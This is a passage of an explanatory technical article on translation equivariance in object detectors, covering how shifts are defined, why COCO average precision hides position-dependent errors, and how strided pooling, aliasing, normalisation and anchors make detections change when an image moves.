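# Translation equivariance of object detectors: why average precision hides shift sensitivity and how to measure it

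## What translation equivariance means for an object detector

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that finds the objects in a picture and marks the location of each with a box. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and radiologists use them to find lesions. Users assume that a detector that finds a person in the middle of the picture would also find that person further left or near the edge. Translation equivariance is the exact version of this assumption. When the content of the picture moves, the detector's boxes move by the same amount and nothing else in its output changes.

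The scores that developers usually report do not measure translation equivariance. Precision, recall and average precision, which the next section defines, compare a detector's output with labelled objects in a fixed set of test pictures, where each object appears in only one position. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two imaginary detectors of people crossing a street. Detector A fits its boxes slightly better than detector B on the test pictures, so A scores higher, but A may do worse than B when the person is at the edge of the picture. Choosing between them for use in a car depends on how each performs across positions, which the test did not measure.

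### What a detector returns

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box, a class such as "person", and a confidence score, used to rank its predictions from most to least certain. We write a box as the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges, in pixels from the top left corner of the image, so (100, 50, 140, 130) is a box 40 pixels wide and 80 tall.

Most detectors first produce many more boxes than there are objects. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple model that outputs a candidate (x, y, w, h, c) for every position in the picture, giving an anchor point, a width, a height and a confidence. Neighbouring positions on the same person yield nearly the same box. Non-maximum suppression is the usual way to remove these duplicates. It keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes every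 other candidate of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining candidates. Most detectors run this step only after training, so the network never learns from its effects (Kumar, 2025, *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*). Because candidates compete, one cannot judge any single prediction apart from the others (Manfredi and Wang, 2020, *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*).

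The standard measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall, and one is five pixels to the right of the other, they share 35 × 80 = 2,800 square pixels and together cover 3,600, so their IoU is 0.78.

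### Translations, orbits and the condition

A translation, or shift, moves image content by a horizontal and a vertical offset without rotating or resizing it. Offsets add, so moving by (5, 0) and then by (3, 2) is the same as moving by (8, 2). The offset (0, 0) changes nothing, and every offset has an opposite that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with these properties a group.

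The same offset t acts on two different kinds of thing. On a picture x, the operation T_t carries every pixel value to its new position. On a detection it adds the offset to the position and leaves the rest alone, so that in the notation of Gerken and colleagues (x, y, w, h, c) becomes (x + t₁, y + t₂, w, h, c). The set of all shifted versions of one picture is its orbit. A detector f is translation equivariant if, for every picture and every offset,

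f(T_t x) = T_t f(x).

An object detector is translation equivariant if shifting the image and then running the detector gives the same boxes as running the detector on the original image and then shifting the boxes by the same amount.

Suppose the detector returns the box (100, 50, 140, 130) for a person, with confidence 0.90. If the picture is shifted by (5, 0), the detector must return (105, 50, 145, 130), class "person", confidence 0.90. It fails if it returns the old box, lowers the confidence to 0.60, changes the label to "bicycle", or adds a second box. An ordinary scoring rule may miss the first of these failures, because many evaluations accept a box as correct when its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. A box of this size that stayed in place would pass until the person had moved more than 13 pixels.

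An idealised detector is translation equivariant because each of its stages is. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the map of responses. The detector then adds to each candidate box the coordinates of the map position it came from, so shifting the map shifts the box. Non-maximum suppression depends only on the candidates' confidences and mutual overlaps, which don't change when all the candidates move together.

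Detectors fall short of this in practice, and non-maximum suppression can magnify a small deviation. If two candidate boxes on the same person have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80, a change of 0.02 in one of them can change which survives, and the final box may jump by several pixels. A proof that the network is equivariant therefore does not guarantee that the final detections are. *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026), which studies quarter turns instead of shifts, states that its proof covers only the network's raw outputs, not box decoding or non-maximum suppression, and that rounding error makes even those outputs only approximately equivariant.

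The condition also does not require the detections to be correct. A detector that never returns a box satisfies it, since an empty list is still empty after any shift. Researchers therefore compare f(T_t x) with the shifted label as well as with the shifted output. Zhao and colleagues use the label, and by that measure a detector that returns no boxes is equally wrong at every offset.

### Why a detector should not be invariant

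Much of the research on shifts concerns image classifiers, which return one label for the whole image. The goal there is translation invariance, f(T_t x) = f(x), so a photograph of a cat should keep the label "cat" when the cat moves. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) defines both invariance and equivariance, and the definitions differ only in whether the transformation also appears on the output. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which a shift leaves the output unchanged.

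*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) splits a classifier into a part f that extracts features and a part g that averages them over all positions and classifies the result. If f is equivariant and g is invariant, the classifier is invariant, because g(f(T_t x)) = g(T_t f(x)) = g(f(x)). The averaging discards position, which a detector needs. A detector's box coordinates should move with the object, while its class, confidence, width and height stay the same. This is why Manfredi and Wang insist on a measure of equivariance for detection, and why a classifier's good performance under shifts is little evidence about a detector's boxes.

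### Edges and fractions of a pixel

Real images have edges, so a shift can push content out of the frame. Suppose a photograph is 640 pixels wide and a person fills the columns from 600 to 640. An offset of (5, 0) cuts off a strip of that person, and the correct box shrinks from 40 pixels wide to 35, so even a perfect detector breaks the rule that the width stays the same. Shifting the content back does not restore the strip. Shifts on a finite frame therefore cannot always be undone and, strictly, do not form a group. The shift also leaves five empty columns on the left, which the tester has to fill.

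One way to shift a picture is to wrap it round, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, define shifts this way because it rearranges the pixels without losing any. The shifts then form a group again, but a car that straddles the edge is split into two halves on opposite sides. Michaeli and colleagues concede that circular shifts make unrealistic pictures, with exceptions such as a retinal scan on a uniform background or the horizontal shifts of a 360-degree camera. Manfredi and Wang move each picture around inside a slightly larger black frame, which keeps every object whole but adds a black border that no camera produces. A third way is to cut a window out of a larger picture and move the window. This comes closest to a moving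 camera, but it loses content on one side and gains new content on the other. Michaeli and colleagues conclude that no network can guarantee a constant output under such shifts, since the object itself may leave the frame.

The edge also matters inside the network, because every convolution on a finite image needs some rule for values beyond the border (*On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, 2020). A later section covers how networks use that rule.

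A camera that pans across a scene rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels, and a half-pixel shift changes the pixel values as well as their positions. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022) gives a one-dimensional example in which a sharp edge has the pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1. A filter doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. At the edge it gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so it detects the edge. If the scene moves by half a pixel, one pixel straddles the edge and the values become 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The single step of 1 is now two steps of 0.5, each of which gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the filter detects nothing.

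Scanvic and colleagues define a fractional shift of a stored image by reconstructing a continuous image from the pixels, moving it, and sampling it again on the original grid. For whole-pixel offsets this agrees with the ordinary shift, so equivariance to all translations includes equivariance to whole-pixel shifts, but equivariance to whole-pixel shifts does not guarantee equivariance to fractional ones. Michaeli and colleagues tested a classifier designed to be invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts. It kept its prediction for 99.998% of test images after a random whole-pixel shift but for only 93.2% after a half-pixel shift, barely better than the unmodified network's 92.0%.

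A detector can also be equivariant to some whole-pixel offsets but not others. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) calls a network periodic-N equivariant if equivariance holds for offsets that are multiples of N pixels but may fail for others. This happens because layers with a stride greater than one skip grid positions. With a stride of two in both directions, exact equivariance holds for only one in four whole-pixel offsets, those that are even in both directions, so a test that uses only even offsets would miss the failures.

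A fair requirement of translation equivariance covers only a restricted set of offsets. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) reaches this point from theory. Shifting a finite image moves blank pixels in and interior pixels out, so the condition should apply only to shifts that relate images that could really occur. For a detector, these are offsets that keep the object, with some margin around it, inside the frame. New boxes in the strip where new content has entered are not errors, and neither are changed boxes next to the strip that vanished. Everywhere else, the classes should stay the same and the confidences should barely change, even for fractional offsets.

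The box needs a tolerance in pixels, and how strict that tolerance is depends on the object's size. A sideways error of one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.95 for a box 40 pixels wide and to 0.82 for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide.

### Moving everything, or moving one object

The equation above describes a whole-image shift, in which everything in the picture moves together, as when a camera pans. In an object move, one object changes place while its background stays still, as when a person walks across a scene. Equivariance then requires that the object's box move with it and that all other boxes stay where they are.

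The second demand does not follow from the first. *Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies* (2026), on robot control, gives the formal reason: when objects move independently, no single element of the group produces the change, so a law about transforming the whole scene does not cover it. Imagine a detector that reports a person only when there is a zebra crossing underneath. It passes when the whole picture shifts, because the crossing moves with the person, but it fails when the person moves two metres off the crossing. Conversely, a detector whose confidences depend on the height of the horizon could handle every object move and still fail when the camera tilts.

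Yu, Wu and Yi (2022) draw the same distinction for rotations in *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection*. They want the box around a chair to turn with the chair, whether or not the rest of the room turns. Nearby objects help a detector recognise the chair, since desks and chairs often appear together, but turning the desk may change the features that the network computes for the chair even though the chair has not moved. They therefore let the network use the shapes of neighbouring objects but not their orientations.

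A whole-image shift that stays clear of the edges preserves every relation between the person and the surroundings, so nothing in the scene can justify a different result. Moving only the person changes their surroundings, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable, for example if the person ends up halfway up a wall. But this test is closer to what a driver would want to know, which is whether the system finds this person at that spot on this road.

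Neither test reproduces what a camera on a moving car records. Kumar observes that such a camera mostly moves forward, so objects grow as they approach and the new image is not a translation of the old one. Yet the same thesis uses translation equivariance to explain why two-dimensional detectors generalise as well as they do, an argument already made in *DEVIANT* (2022). If an equivariant network places an object at (u, v), it places that object at (u + a, v + b) when the image shifts by (a, b), so it handles positions absent from its training data.

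The deduction is valid, but it assumes that the whole network satisfies the condition exactly. Gerken and colleagues do not assume this of standard detectors, which they think would have to learn the property from data, and Manfredi and Wang found that detectors of three common designs respond to a shift of a single pixel. A simpler explanation for the success of two-dimensional detectors is that their training images show people in many different places.

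## How average precision is computed and what it discards

Average precision (AP) is the standard score for object detectors. Going through its calculation step by step shows where information about position drops out.

### From boxes to a single score

Average precision is usually computed with the procedure from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects of 80 classes. Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote its evaluation program, which first decides which predictions are correct, one class and one image at a time. It takes the predictions in order of confidence, highest first, and pairs each with the labelled box it overlaps most among those not yet paired, provided their IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5. A prediction with a partner is a true positive (TP), a prediction without one is a false positive (FP), and a labelled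 object without one is a false negative (FN), or miss. Each labelled box can be paired with only one prediction, so a second predicted box on the same person is a false positive.

Precision is the proportion of predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the proportion of labelled objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). Both depend on the confidence threshold for keeping a prediction. Keeping only boxes with a confidence above 0.9 usually gives high precision and low recall, while keeping everything above 0.1 usually gives the opposite. AP summarises precision and recall across all thresholds.

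The evaluation program pools the predictions from all test images, sorts them by confidence, and computes the running precision and recall after each one. Recall never falls as the program moves down the list, while precision rises with each correct detection and falls with each false positive. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. COCO smooths the curve by replacing each precision value with the highest one reached at the same or any greater recall. It then averages the smoothed precision at 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), counting levels the detector never reaches as zero.

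*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak et al., 2022) gives an example in which a detector makes ten predictions for ten objects and one prediction is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, precision starts at 0 and rises to 9/10 at the end of the list. Smoothing lifts the whole curve to 0.9 up to a recall of 0.9, so AP is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and AP is 0.90. Only the ranking differs between the two cases, and in the second, removing the false positive would not change AP.

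AP50 is the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the classes. COCO's main score, mAP, is the mean AP over all classes and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. It reduces 80,800 precision values (101 recall levels × 80 classes × 10 thresholds) to one number. PyTorch uses the same thresholds, recall levels and number of classes by default, so many developers who report mAP use these settings without choosing them.

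### Where position drops out

The program uses position only when it measures the overlap between a predicted and a labelled box, and only the boxes' position relative to each other affects the result. A box five pixels to the left of its object has the same IoU in the middle of the picture as in a corner, as it should. But Dollár and Lin's program then stores only identity numbers, confidences and pairings for each image, without box coordinates, and the later steps work from that record. It reports separate scores for small, medium and large objects, with boundaries at areas of 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, but not for different locations. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, an early and influential study by Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, also leaves out location, though it examines the effects of occlusion, size, aspect ratio, viewpoint and the visibility of parts.

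Each object appears in only one place, so it contributes only one outcome. The calculation then pools outcomes from all places, and the test set determines how much each place counts. Overall recall is exactly the sum of w × R over all zones of the picture, where w is the share of objects that lie in a zone and R is the proportion of those objects that the detector finds.

Take a test set of 100 objects, 80 of them central and 20 near the border, and two detectors:

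| | Found of 80 central objects | Found of 20 border objects | Recall on this test set | Recall with half the objects at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 76 (0.95) | 8 (0.40) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Detector B | 67 (0.84) | 17 (0.85) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The two detectors tie on this test set, although A misses more than half of the objects near the border and B is about as reliable there as anywhere else. They tie only because the split is 80:20. A would win if fewer than a fifth of the objects were at the border, and B would win if more were. The last column assumes that each detector keeps its hit rate in each zone when the proportions change, which may not be true if border objects also differ in size or are cut off by the frame.

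AP is not exactly such a weighted average, because predictions from all zones are ranked together. Suppose a detector gives every border prediction a lower confidence than any central one. The AP within each zone does not change, but the pooled AP may fall, since the correct border predictions now rank below all the false alarms from the centre. A bias against the border can therefore lower AP, but so can blurred images or a difficult class, and a reader cannot tell these causes apart from the score. Zone precision avoids this mixing by computing AP for one zone at a time.

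PASCAL VOC was an annual competition that did much to establish the standard evaluation of detectors. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, required a dataset that did not favour centred objects. They used personal photographs from Flickr because pictures that researchers had taken for an earlier round tended to show large, well-lit, central objects. This changed the images but not how detectors were scored. Personal photographs have a photographer's bias of their own, and even a perfectly even spread of objects would only give every position equal weight in the score. A detector that is weak at the left edge would still get the same average precision as one that is equally weak at the right edge.

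### Changes that cancel out

Running the same test on the original images and on images shifted by one pixel only partly solves the problem, because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a detector finds 84 of 100 objects in the original images. After the shift, it loses 8 of those and finds 8 that it had missed, so recall is 0.84 both times even though 16 of the 100 outcomes have changed. If those 16 objects were people in front of a car, a movement too small for a driver to notice would have made 8 of them vanish from the detector's output and 8 appear.

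If a detector's recall is 0.84 in two runs, anywhere from 0 to 32 of every 100 objects may be found in one run and missed in the other. The number is 0 if the detector finds the same 84 objects both times, and 32 if in the second run it finds all 16 objects it missed in the first but misses 16 others. If the runs were independent, the number would be about 27 on average. Finding where a detector lies in this range requires comparing the outcomes object by object. Alternatively, one can choose the shift separately for each image so that gains and losses do not offset each other. ΔAP is based on this idea and measures the gap between the best and worst AP obtainable in this way.

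AP can also stay constant when no object switches between detected and missed. As Jena and colleagues note, AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. Squaring every confidence in a test turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.5 into 0.25 but preserves the order, so AP stays the same. A shift that lowered all confidences without changing their order would likewise leave AP unchanged, but a braking system that responds only to pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.7 would then miss some of them.

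AP can also miss surplus boxes. A detector that adds a second, weak box to a person after a shift violates equivariance, but a false positive near the bottom of the ranking lowers AP little or not at all. Jena and colleagues studied this effect in models that outline objects instead of boxing them, which are also scored with AP. For the class "airplane", one change of settings raised AP by one point and tripled the number of false positives. In another comparison, a gentler method of removing duplicates added 286 false positives and 5 true positives, and the extra false positives did not lower AP. DETR is a detector that always makes 100 predictions per image. Replacing each "background" prediction with the next most likely class raised its mAP by two points, although a user would then see 100 claimed objects in every image.

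### What one pixel does to the score

AP is much more sensitive to the placement of boxes than to weak duplicates. The effect depends on the size of the object, as a simple calculation shows. Move a perfect box by one pixel, either sideways or diagonally, and count how many of COCO's ten IoU thresholds it still meets:

| Size of box | IoU after a sideways move | Thresholds met | IoU after a diagonal move | Thresholds met |
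|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.68 | 4 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.94 | 9 | 0.88 | 8 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.96 | 10 |

If a detector found every 10 × 10 pixel object with no false alarms, but placed every box one pixel too far to the right, its mAP would be 0.70 and its AP50 would be 1.00. With 100 × 100 pixel objects and the same error, both scores would be 1.00.

Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured the effect on COCO's validation pictures. Borji moved each box by one pixel in a random direction, out of eight, and computed the scores again. One run used the labelled boxes themselves as predictions, which gives a perfect starting point. The other used the output of Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector. No picture changed and no detector ran a second time, so the drop comes from the boxes alone:

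| Fall after a move of one pixel | Labelled boxes as predictions | Predictions of Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| AP50 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| AP at IoU 0.75 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| mAP, small objects | 41.7% | 23.1% |
| mAP, medium objects | 13.4% | 5.85% |
| mAP, large objects | 1.7% | 1.38% |

Shifting Mask R-CNN's boxes by two pixels lowered its mAP by 20.1%, more than twice the drop from a one-pixel shift. Mask R-CNN probably loses less than the perfect detector because its boxes were never exact. A random shift improves some of them, and others had already failed the strict thresholds. When Borji shifted all boxes in the same direction, shifting them left lowered mAP about as much as shifting them right. mAP therefore drops sharply when boxes shift, but it doesn't show the direction of an error or where in the image it occurred.

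Suppose a detector finds every object before and after the image shifts one pixel to the right, with unchanged confidences, but its boxes stay where they were. This same violation of equivariance lowers mAP from 1.00 to 0.70 on the 10 × 10 objects and does not lower it at all on the 100 × 100 objects. A large fall in mAP on a dataset full of distant pedestrians may therefore mean that a car's detector has lost people, or only that their boxes are a pixel off.

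The test itself can cause a drop in mAP. If the tester shifts the images by half a pixel but rounds the shifted labels to whole pixels, a perfect box 10 pixels wide will have an IoU of 0.90 with its label and miss the strictest threshold. The measured mAP on such objects would be 0.90 even if the detector located all of them perfectly.

AP50 removes most of this noise, but its threshold accepts a box displaced from its object by a third of its width. For large objects, AP50 would therefore not reveal that a detector's boxes hardly moved when the image shifted. Reporting both scores helps identify what changed. If mAP falls and AP50 does not, the detector probably still finds the objects but places their boxes slightly off. Measuring how far each box strays from its expected place, and counting lost objects separately, is clearer than either score.

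Borji calls AP "overly sensitive" to the precision of boxes and proposes complementary evaluations, such as asking people how good a box is or feeding the boxes to a later stage of processing. That criticism seems fair for large-scale rankings of detectors. But a test of equivariance sometimes needs to measure a one-pixel difference in a box, and mAP weights that difference by the size of the object and combines it with everything else it measures.

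### Criticism of mAP as a summary

Criticism of mAP predates the current generation of detectors and has continued in 2025 and 2026. Much of it is that the metric merges different errors. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows three sets of detections for one photograph that have the same AP but very different precision-recall curves. The sets also have different faults, and one has visibly worse boxes. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, likewise objects that AP does not separate the effects of misses and false alarms. It still reports mAP because that remains the most common metric.

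Averaging over classes can hide a single miss. *LFA* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a car's detector at run time and flags frames in which the detector has probably made an error. Earlier monitors of this kind learned from the mAP of each frame. If a frame contains four classes of object and the detector misses one of five pedestrians but gets everything else right, the AP is 0.80 for pedestrians and 1.00 for the other three classes, so the mAP is 0.95. *LFA* therefore marks a frame as an error if any labelled object has no matching detection.

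*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested detectors on objects cut out of COCO pictures and placed on other natural backgrounds. The detector YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP, but its missed objects per image rose by 158.6%. Both figures can describe the same change. A detector that goes from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing 13 has 2.6 times as many misses, but its recall has only fallen from 0.95 to 0.87. Because it missed few objects to begin with, a large relative rise in misses lowers a score based on successes only slightly. When an already good detector is used in a car, the number of misses is closer to what matters for pedestrians' safety.

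The choice of metric also changes how the detectors rank. Of the five detectors in that experiment, Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses, 227.1%, but the second-best retention of AP, 0.89. Deformable DETR had the smallest rise, 90.2%, but retained only 0.81. Some of this disagreement may arise because Zlotnikov and colleagues counted misses at a fixed confidence of 0.25, while AP covers the whole ranking of detections. However, they found that most objects were missed because the detectors had formed fewer candidate boxes, not simply because detections had fallen below the cut-off.

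Other critics show that the score depends on conventions. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) discusses detectors that search for descriptions such as "red car" and a flaw in their scores that an earlier benchmark called the inflated AP problem. A model that cannot distinguish colours can put both a "red car" and a "blue car" box on every car. Half the boxes under each label are then wrong, but every car is found, so the model still gets an mAP of 0.50. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) studies systems that combine several detectors, or several versions of the input, by a vote. Their mAP changes with whether a box needs one vote, a majority or all of them, so a change in the score may come from the voting rule rather than the detectors. Programs that return boxes without confidences cannot be ranked in the usual way. *Éclair* (2025), a model that reads the layout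 of documents, is one of these. It yields a single point on the precision-recall plane instead of a curve, so it fits badly into comparisons by mAP.

Little of this criticism is about position, and a better summary does not necessarily bring position back. Oksuz and colleagues propose an alternative, the LRP error (for localisation, recall and precision). It adds up the misses, the false alarms and a box error between 0 and 1 for each correct detection, and divides the total by the number of all three kinds of outcome:

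LRP = (sum of box errors + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN).

LRP error accounts for badly placed boxes and can be split into components that show what went wrong, which AP cannot do. But if detectors A and B from the example above have exact boxes and raise no false alarms, both have an LRP error of 16/100 = 0.16, because the formula pools objects from all image positions, just as recall does.

### The case for averages

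One good reason researchers have kept mAP is that it lets them compare results across years and studies. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that from 2009 the organisers added new pictures to the old ones instead of replacing them, so that anyone could score the methods of 2009 to 2012 on the same 2009 test set. *SULAND v2* (2026), a dataset for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, likewise keeps AP50 so that its results can be compared with those of earlier studies. It also reports precision and recall at a confidence threshold fixed on validation data, because a missed mine is worse than a false alarm.

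Averages are also less noisy than the scores they combine. The recall of 0.84 in the example is based on 100 objects and has a standard error of about 0.04, while detector A's recall of 0.40 at the border is based on 20 objects and has a standard error of about 0.11. The gap between 0.40 and 0.85 is too large to be explained by chance, but a gap of 0.10 between two detectors at the border could easily be due to chance. Dividing a test set into many zones and 80 classes soon leaves some cells with few objects or none. Even pooled scores can differ by chance, so the organisers of PASCAL VOC introduced a bootstrap test that recomputes the scores on many random resamples of the test set.

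Some evidence suggests that simple counts of hits and misses are also useful for driving. In *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, Hoss (2023) cites work in which metrics built on these counts predicted driving performance better than metrics designed around the car's planner. Hoss also notes that the traditional metrics ignore how relevant an object is to the driving task. If a detector boxes only the rear end of a long truck, the IoU with the full label may be below 0.5, and the test records a miss and a false alarm, even though the car behind needs to know about the rear end.

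These arguments justify using mAP to decide which of 50 detectors is generally the strongest on a given kind of photograph, but not to infer that the winner is reliable at every position. If anything, scoring all detectors on the same pictures weakens that inference, because each position then has the same weight for every detector, and a weakness in a rarely occupied corner will barely lower any of their scores. Zhao and colleagues observe that research on equivariant networks often assumes that more equivariant models will have lower errors on large datasets, and so evaluates them with the standard scores. Detectors A and B show how that can go wrong. The PASCAL retrospective also warns against using benchmark scores to discard new ideas, since progress over the years of the competition was less steady than one might expect, and promising methods sometimes needed time to mature.

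Zhao and colleagues average over pictures at one offset at a time, which gives a separate score for each offset, so averaging as such is not at fault. Noise is also easier to control in a shift test than in a comparison of zones. Central and border objects are different, so a difference in recall between them may come from their size, their class or chance in sampling. When a tester shifts the same picture, each object serves as its own control. If a detector that gives identical output for identical input finds a person in the original picture and misses the same person after a one-pixel shift, sampling error cannot explain the change.

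## Why a detector's output changes when the image shifts

If sampling error cannot explain why a detector loses a person after a one-pixel shift, the cause must be in the detector's own computation. Real detectors contain stages that are not equivariant. Some of these cause small deviations, and others turn a small deviation into a lost box.

### Skipped grid positions

A detector's network shrinks the picture step by step, mainly to save computation. One common method is max pooling, which replaces each small group of neighbouring values with the largest of them. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* shows how a shift can change the result, using the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. With groups of two and a stride of two, pooling takes the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,0), (1,1) and returns 0 1 0 1. If the row moves one position to the left and wraps round, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Pooling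 now takes the pairs (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0) and returns 1 1 1 1. No shift turns 0 1 0 1 into 1 1 1 1, so the layer is not equivariant.

The layer loses equivariance because it keeps only every second value, not because it takes the maximum. If it kept the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, the first row would give 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 and the second 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0, the same pattern moved one place. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* that such a layer reads the same grid positions whether or not its input has moved. A convolution with a stride of two also loses equivariance, because it is equivalent to an ordinary convolution that then keeps only every second value.

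Each halving of the resolution doubles the smallest shift that realigns the image with the grid. After five halvings, neighbouring cells of the feature map are 32 pixels apart (a stride of 32). The image can then align with the grid in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and the design guarantees equivariance only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels in both directions. Many detectors also predict from finer maps. RetinaNet's finest map has a stride of 8 and CenterNet's has a stride of 4, but the networks build these maps partly by enlarging coarser ones, so the finer stride does not restore the equivariance lost in the coarse layers.

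Losing the guarantee does not always cause a visible error. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, use the sampling theorem to explain when skipping positions is harmless. The theorem states that a grid captures a signal completely if it samples at least twice per cycle of the signal's finest detail. With a stride of two, a filter that responds only when a headlight is exactly at its centre will respond to headlights on even pixels and miss those on odd pixels. A filter whose response fades gradually over several pixels will respond in both cases. The strengths at individual cells will still differ, but their total will not. The distortion caused by a response that is too sharp for the grid is called aliasing.

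Azulay and Weiss found that modern networks have sharp responses in their late layers. They trained small classifiers on features from successive depths of three networks and shifted the input by one pixel. With early-layer features, the predicted class changed for fewer than 5% of images, and this proportion rose with depth.

Blurring a feature map before skipping values removes detail too fine for the coarser grid to represent, and a later section covers how much this helps detectors. Azulay and Weiss also show why blurring cannot fully solve the problem. For example, two rows of seven values might each contain a single 1, in the fourth position of one row and the third position of the other. Blurring with the weights 1 4 6 4 1 gives 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 and 1 4 6 4 1 0 0. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0, and both rows still add up to 8. If the next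 step sets every value below 5 to zero, as an activation function with a threshold might, the first row becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second 0 6 0 0. Whether the feature survives still depends on its position, despite the blur.

Aliasing errors are recognisable because they repeat with the grid. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* shows this with a small classifier of handwritten digits that averages its features over all positions. As the digit moves, accuracy peaks at offsets of 2, 4 and 6 pixels with a pooling size of 2, and at multiples of 3 and 4 with pooling sizes of 3 and 4. For a modified version of VGG-16, a much larger network, only faint vertical bands remain, and accuracy falls by at most about 0.04 on digit images 128 pixels wide. The unmodified network loses almost all its accuracy at some offsets. Averaging hides much of the variation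 in these classifiers, but a detector lacks this protection because it reads individual cells of the feature map.

### Normalisation layers

Networks also use normalisation layers between convolutions to rescale their feature maps, which makes training more stable. Scanvic and colleagues worked out which of these layers preserve equivariance. A feature map has one channel for each filter, and a normalisation layer processes the channels in up to three steps. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then multiplies by learned factors and adds learned offsets.

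Their first theorem is that a normalisation layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts if and only if its learned factors and offsets are the same at every position, or it has none. If they vary by position, a shift moves the features but not the learned values, so the same feature can be scaled and offset differently after the shift.

The second theorem concerns fractional shifts. The layer must meet the first condition and also compute its standard deviation over at least all positions in the map. A layer that computes a separate standard deviation at each position divides one varying signal by another, and the result can contain finer detail than the grid can hold. How the layer computes its mean doesn't matter, because subtracting one signal from another adds no finer detail.

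| Layer | Standard deviation computed over | Equivariant to whole-pixel shifts | Equivariant to fractional shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | pictures in the batch and positions | yes | yes |
| Instance normalisation | positions | yes | yes |
| Layer normalisation per position | channels | yes | no |
| Layer normalisation of the whole map | channels and positions | no | no |
| Alias-free layer normalisation | channels and positions | yes | yes |

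Layer normalisation of the whole map is not shift-equivariant, because its learned factors vary with position. Scanvic and colleagues checked the theorems on feature maps from the classifier ResNet-18 by comparing the result of shifting before the layer with that of shifting after it. Normalising the whole map gave an error of about 0.5 for both whole-pixel and fractional shifts. Normalising per position gave 0.0024 for fractional shifts, and every other error was below 0.00001. Detectors built on ResNet use batch normalisation, so normalisation is unlikely to explain their sensitivity to shifts. However, the tests used circular shifts, which keep all the content in the frame. When real content enters and leaves the frame, the mean and standard deviation of the picture may change.

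### Cells, anchors and thresholds

A detection head turns the feature maps into boxes. In many detectors, each cell of the map has a set of preset boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, the head predicts a confidence and a correction that moves and resizes the anchor to fit the object. CenterNet has no anchors and predicts which cell contains an object's centre.

A small shift can move an object's centre from one grid cell to the next. Suppose that cells are 8 pixels wide and an object's centre lies at column 7.5. It falls in the cell that covers columns 0 to 8, whose own centre is at 4, so the correct correction is 3.5 pixels to the right. After the image shifts one pixel to the right, the object's centre is at 8.5, in the next cell, whose centre is at 12, so the correction should be 3.5 pixels to the left. The image has hardly changed, but a different cell must now predict the opposite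 correction. The original correction applies again only after a shift of 8 pixels.

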